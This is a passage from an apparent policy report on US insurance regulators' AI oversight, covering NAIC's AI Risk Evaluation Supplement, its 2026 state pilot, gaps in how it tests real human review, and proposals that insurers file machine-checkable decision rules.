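US insurance regulators can inspect insurers without an AI law because they already have the power to examine insurers' finances and treatment of customers. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which states can issue to the insurers they supervise. The bulletin states that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law and that insurers are expected to have a written programme for governing AI. It also states that examiners may ask how insurers developed, tested or bought their models.

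NAIC has since drafted a set of questionnaires for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and originally the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, NAIC changed the name to reduce confusion about the supplement's purpose. It is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

Version 5.0 of the draft, included in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts:

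| Exhibit | What examiners can request |
|---|---|
| A | the number of AI systems in areas such as claims and fraud, the types of model, and an inventory with each model's use, risk and impact |
| B | the programme for governing AI, how the insurer tests its own and vendors' systems, how it finds errors, and whether a person is involved |
| C | each high-risk model's version, vendor, limitations, testing and role in decisions |
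| D | the data behind the models, such as medical records, facial analysis or social media, and who supplied it |

The insurer decides which models are high-risk, but examiners can ask how it made that decision. They can also ask whether it cut staff when it introduced a system, which could be useful to know if the remaining employees have to review more referrals.

The draft treats generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, as machine learning and counts them separately. The European guidelines leave some doubt about common regression models. The same scorecard could therefore be on an insurer's list of AI models in Wisconsin but, on one reading of the guidelines, not count as AI in Germany.

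### The 2026 pilot

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing the questionnaires in March 2026. Some used them in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately.

Insurers had objected before the pilot began (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). A trade association for life insurers, commenting on an earlier draft, asked for a more targeted tool that protected confidential information (NAIC, *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*). Under version 5.0 of the tool, examiners are to narrow their questions for limited examinations and cite the confidentiality laws that protect the answers.

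As of August, NAIC planned to run the pilot through September, hold two rounds of public comment and consider a final version at its autumn meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists that meeting for 14–17 November in Dallas.

California's insurance department is also asking insurers how they use AI and plans a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

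### What the questionnaires would miss

If examiners sent all four exhibits to the insurer that has the four-row table, they would learn that it uses a fraud model in claims, which version is running and when someone last tested it. The answers would fill a gap in the DMN file, which can stay the same when the model changes.

But no question is specifically about the 0.8 threshold or the rows of the table. The closest is an entry in Exhibit C for a model's limitations and any "guardrails", where the insurer could write that the system never denies a claim on an active policy without human review. An examiner would need the table to test that statement.

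A system without a learned model might not appear in Exhibits C and D. NAIC's draft defines an AI model as something that "learns from data", which would exclude Cigna's list of procedures and diagnoses. The draft's definition of an AI system is broader and could arguably include such a list, but the detailed questions are mostly about models. Examiners can still inspect the list under their ordinary powers over claims handling, if they know to ask for it.

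Examiners also need to know whether human review is real. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC working group in August that insurers should be able to show a case in which a person challenged, changed or stopped a result. When asked about governance, insurers most often tell him that a human is in the loop, usually in conversation rather than in written procedures.

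An insurer can easily find one example of an employee overruling the software in a year's worth of claims, so an examiner should also ask how often employees disagree with it and how long they spend on each case. An insurer whose employees overruled one recommendation in 100,000 could satisfy Imsirovic's test and still have very little human review.

### Does any authority require machine-readable rules or proofs?

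None of the European or NAIC requirements above obliges a private insurer to provide its rules in a form that software can run, or to prove that those rules satisfy a constraint. An insurer can answer NAIC's questions in prose. The AI Act requires documentation of a system's logic and testing, but not a formal proof. The CJEU's two judgments concern explanations for people, and a machine-readable file may not help them.

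Public bodies do publish some of their own rules this way, as CMS does with Medicare's code pairs and the Dutch government does with permit rules. A 2024 CMS rule goes partway towards requiring the same of insurers. By January 2027, Medicare Advantage plans and some others must let doctors' software look up which services need prior authorization and which documents the plan wants, but the plans don't have to share the logic they use to approve or deny a request.

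In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed going further by requiring companies that sell securities backed by loans to file a Python program showing how the borrowers' payments would reach investors. Investors could have run the program with their own assumptions about defaults, much as an auditor can try different scores in a decision table. The commission left the requirement out of its final rules in 2014.

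### Should insurers have to file executable rules?

Requiring insurers to file their decision tables could save examiners work, because they could check an insurer's promise about active policies in seconds without asking for customer data or the vendor's model. Examiners could also run the same test claims through the filed table and the insurer's live system to see whether the results differ. The HHS Office of Inspector General used a similar method to find faults in states' Medicaid systems.

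Cost is a serious objection. Many insurers probably have rules scattered across old programs, and rewriting them as tables would be expensive and could introduce mistakes. Language models could help, but GPT-5.1's results on the Dutch permit rules suggest that people would need to check the tables carefully. Some rules would also need full FEEL, which is harder to check.

A filed table could also conflict with the wording of the policy. In the Cigna case, the court distinguished the company's coverage guidelines from the patients' plans. The law would have to make clear that an insurer can't use its table to take away a benefit the policy promises.

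Insurers may also worry that fraudsters would exploit a leaked threshold. Examiners can keep a filing confidential, though, and an insurer could replace the exact threshold with a symbol if the constraint holds for any value. For example, the proof about the four-row table still holds if 0.8 is replaced with an unknown *t* between 0 and 1.

Insurers might move rules out of the table and into the model to avoid scrutiny. This could hide policies such as how much an earlier claim counts against a customer, so examiners would still need to ask the questions about models and data. It wouldn't get around a ban on automatic denials, because a table that denied claims based on the model's output would fail the check.

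Regulators could also trust a proof too much, and an insurer might advertise a passed check as official approval of its claims handling.

A narrower requirement would avoid much of the cost. Insurers could file only the rules that can deny or reduce a payment without a person's involvement, and record which rule caused each automatic denial. An examiner could then look for automatic denials that didn't match a filed rule. The insurer with the four-row table would have to file only the row for lapsed policies.

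States could try this without a new law. The NAIC's exhibits are optional, and each state can change or add questions. An examiner with the power to inspect an insurer's claims records could therefore ask for these rules and the matching log in the next examination.
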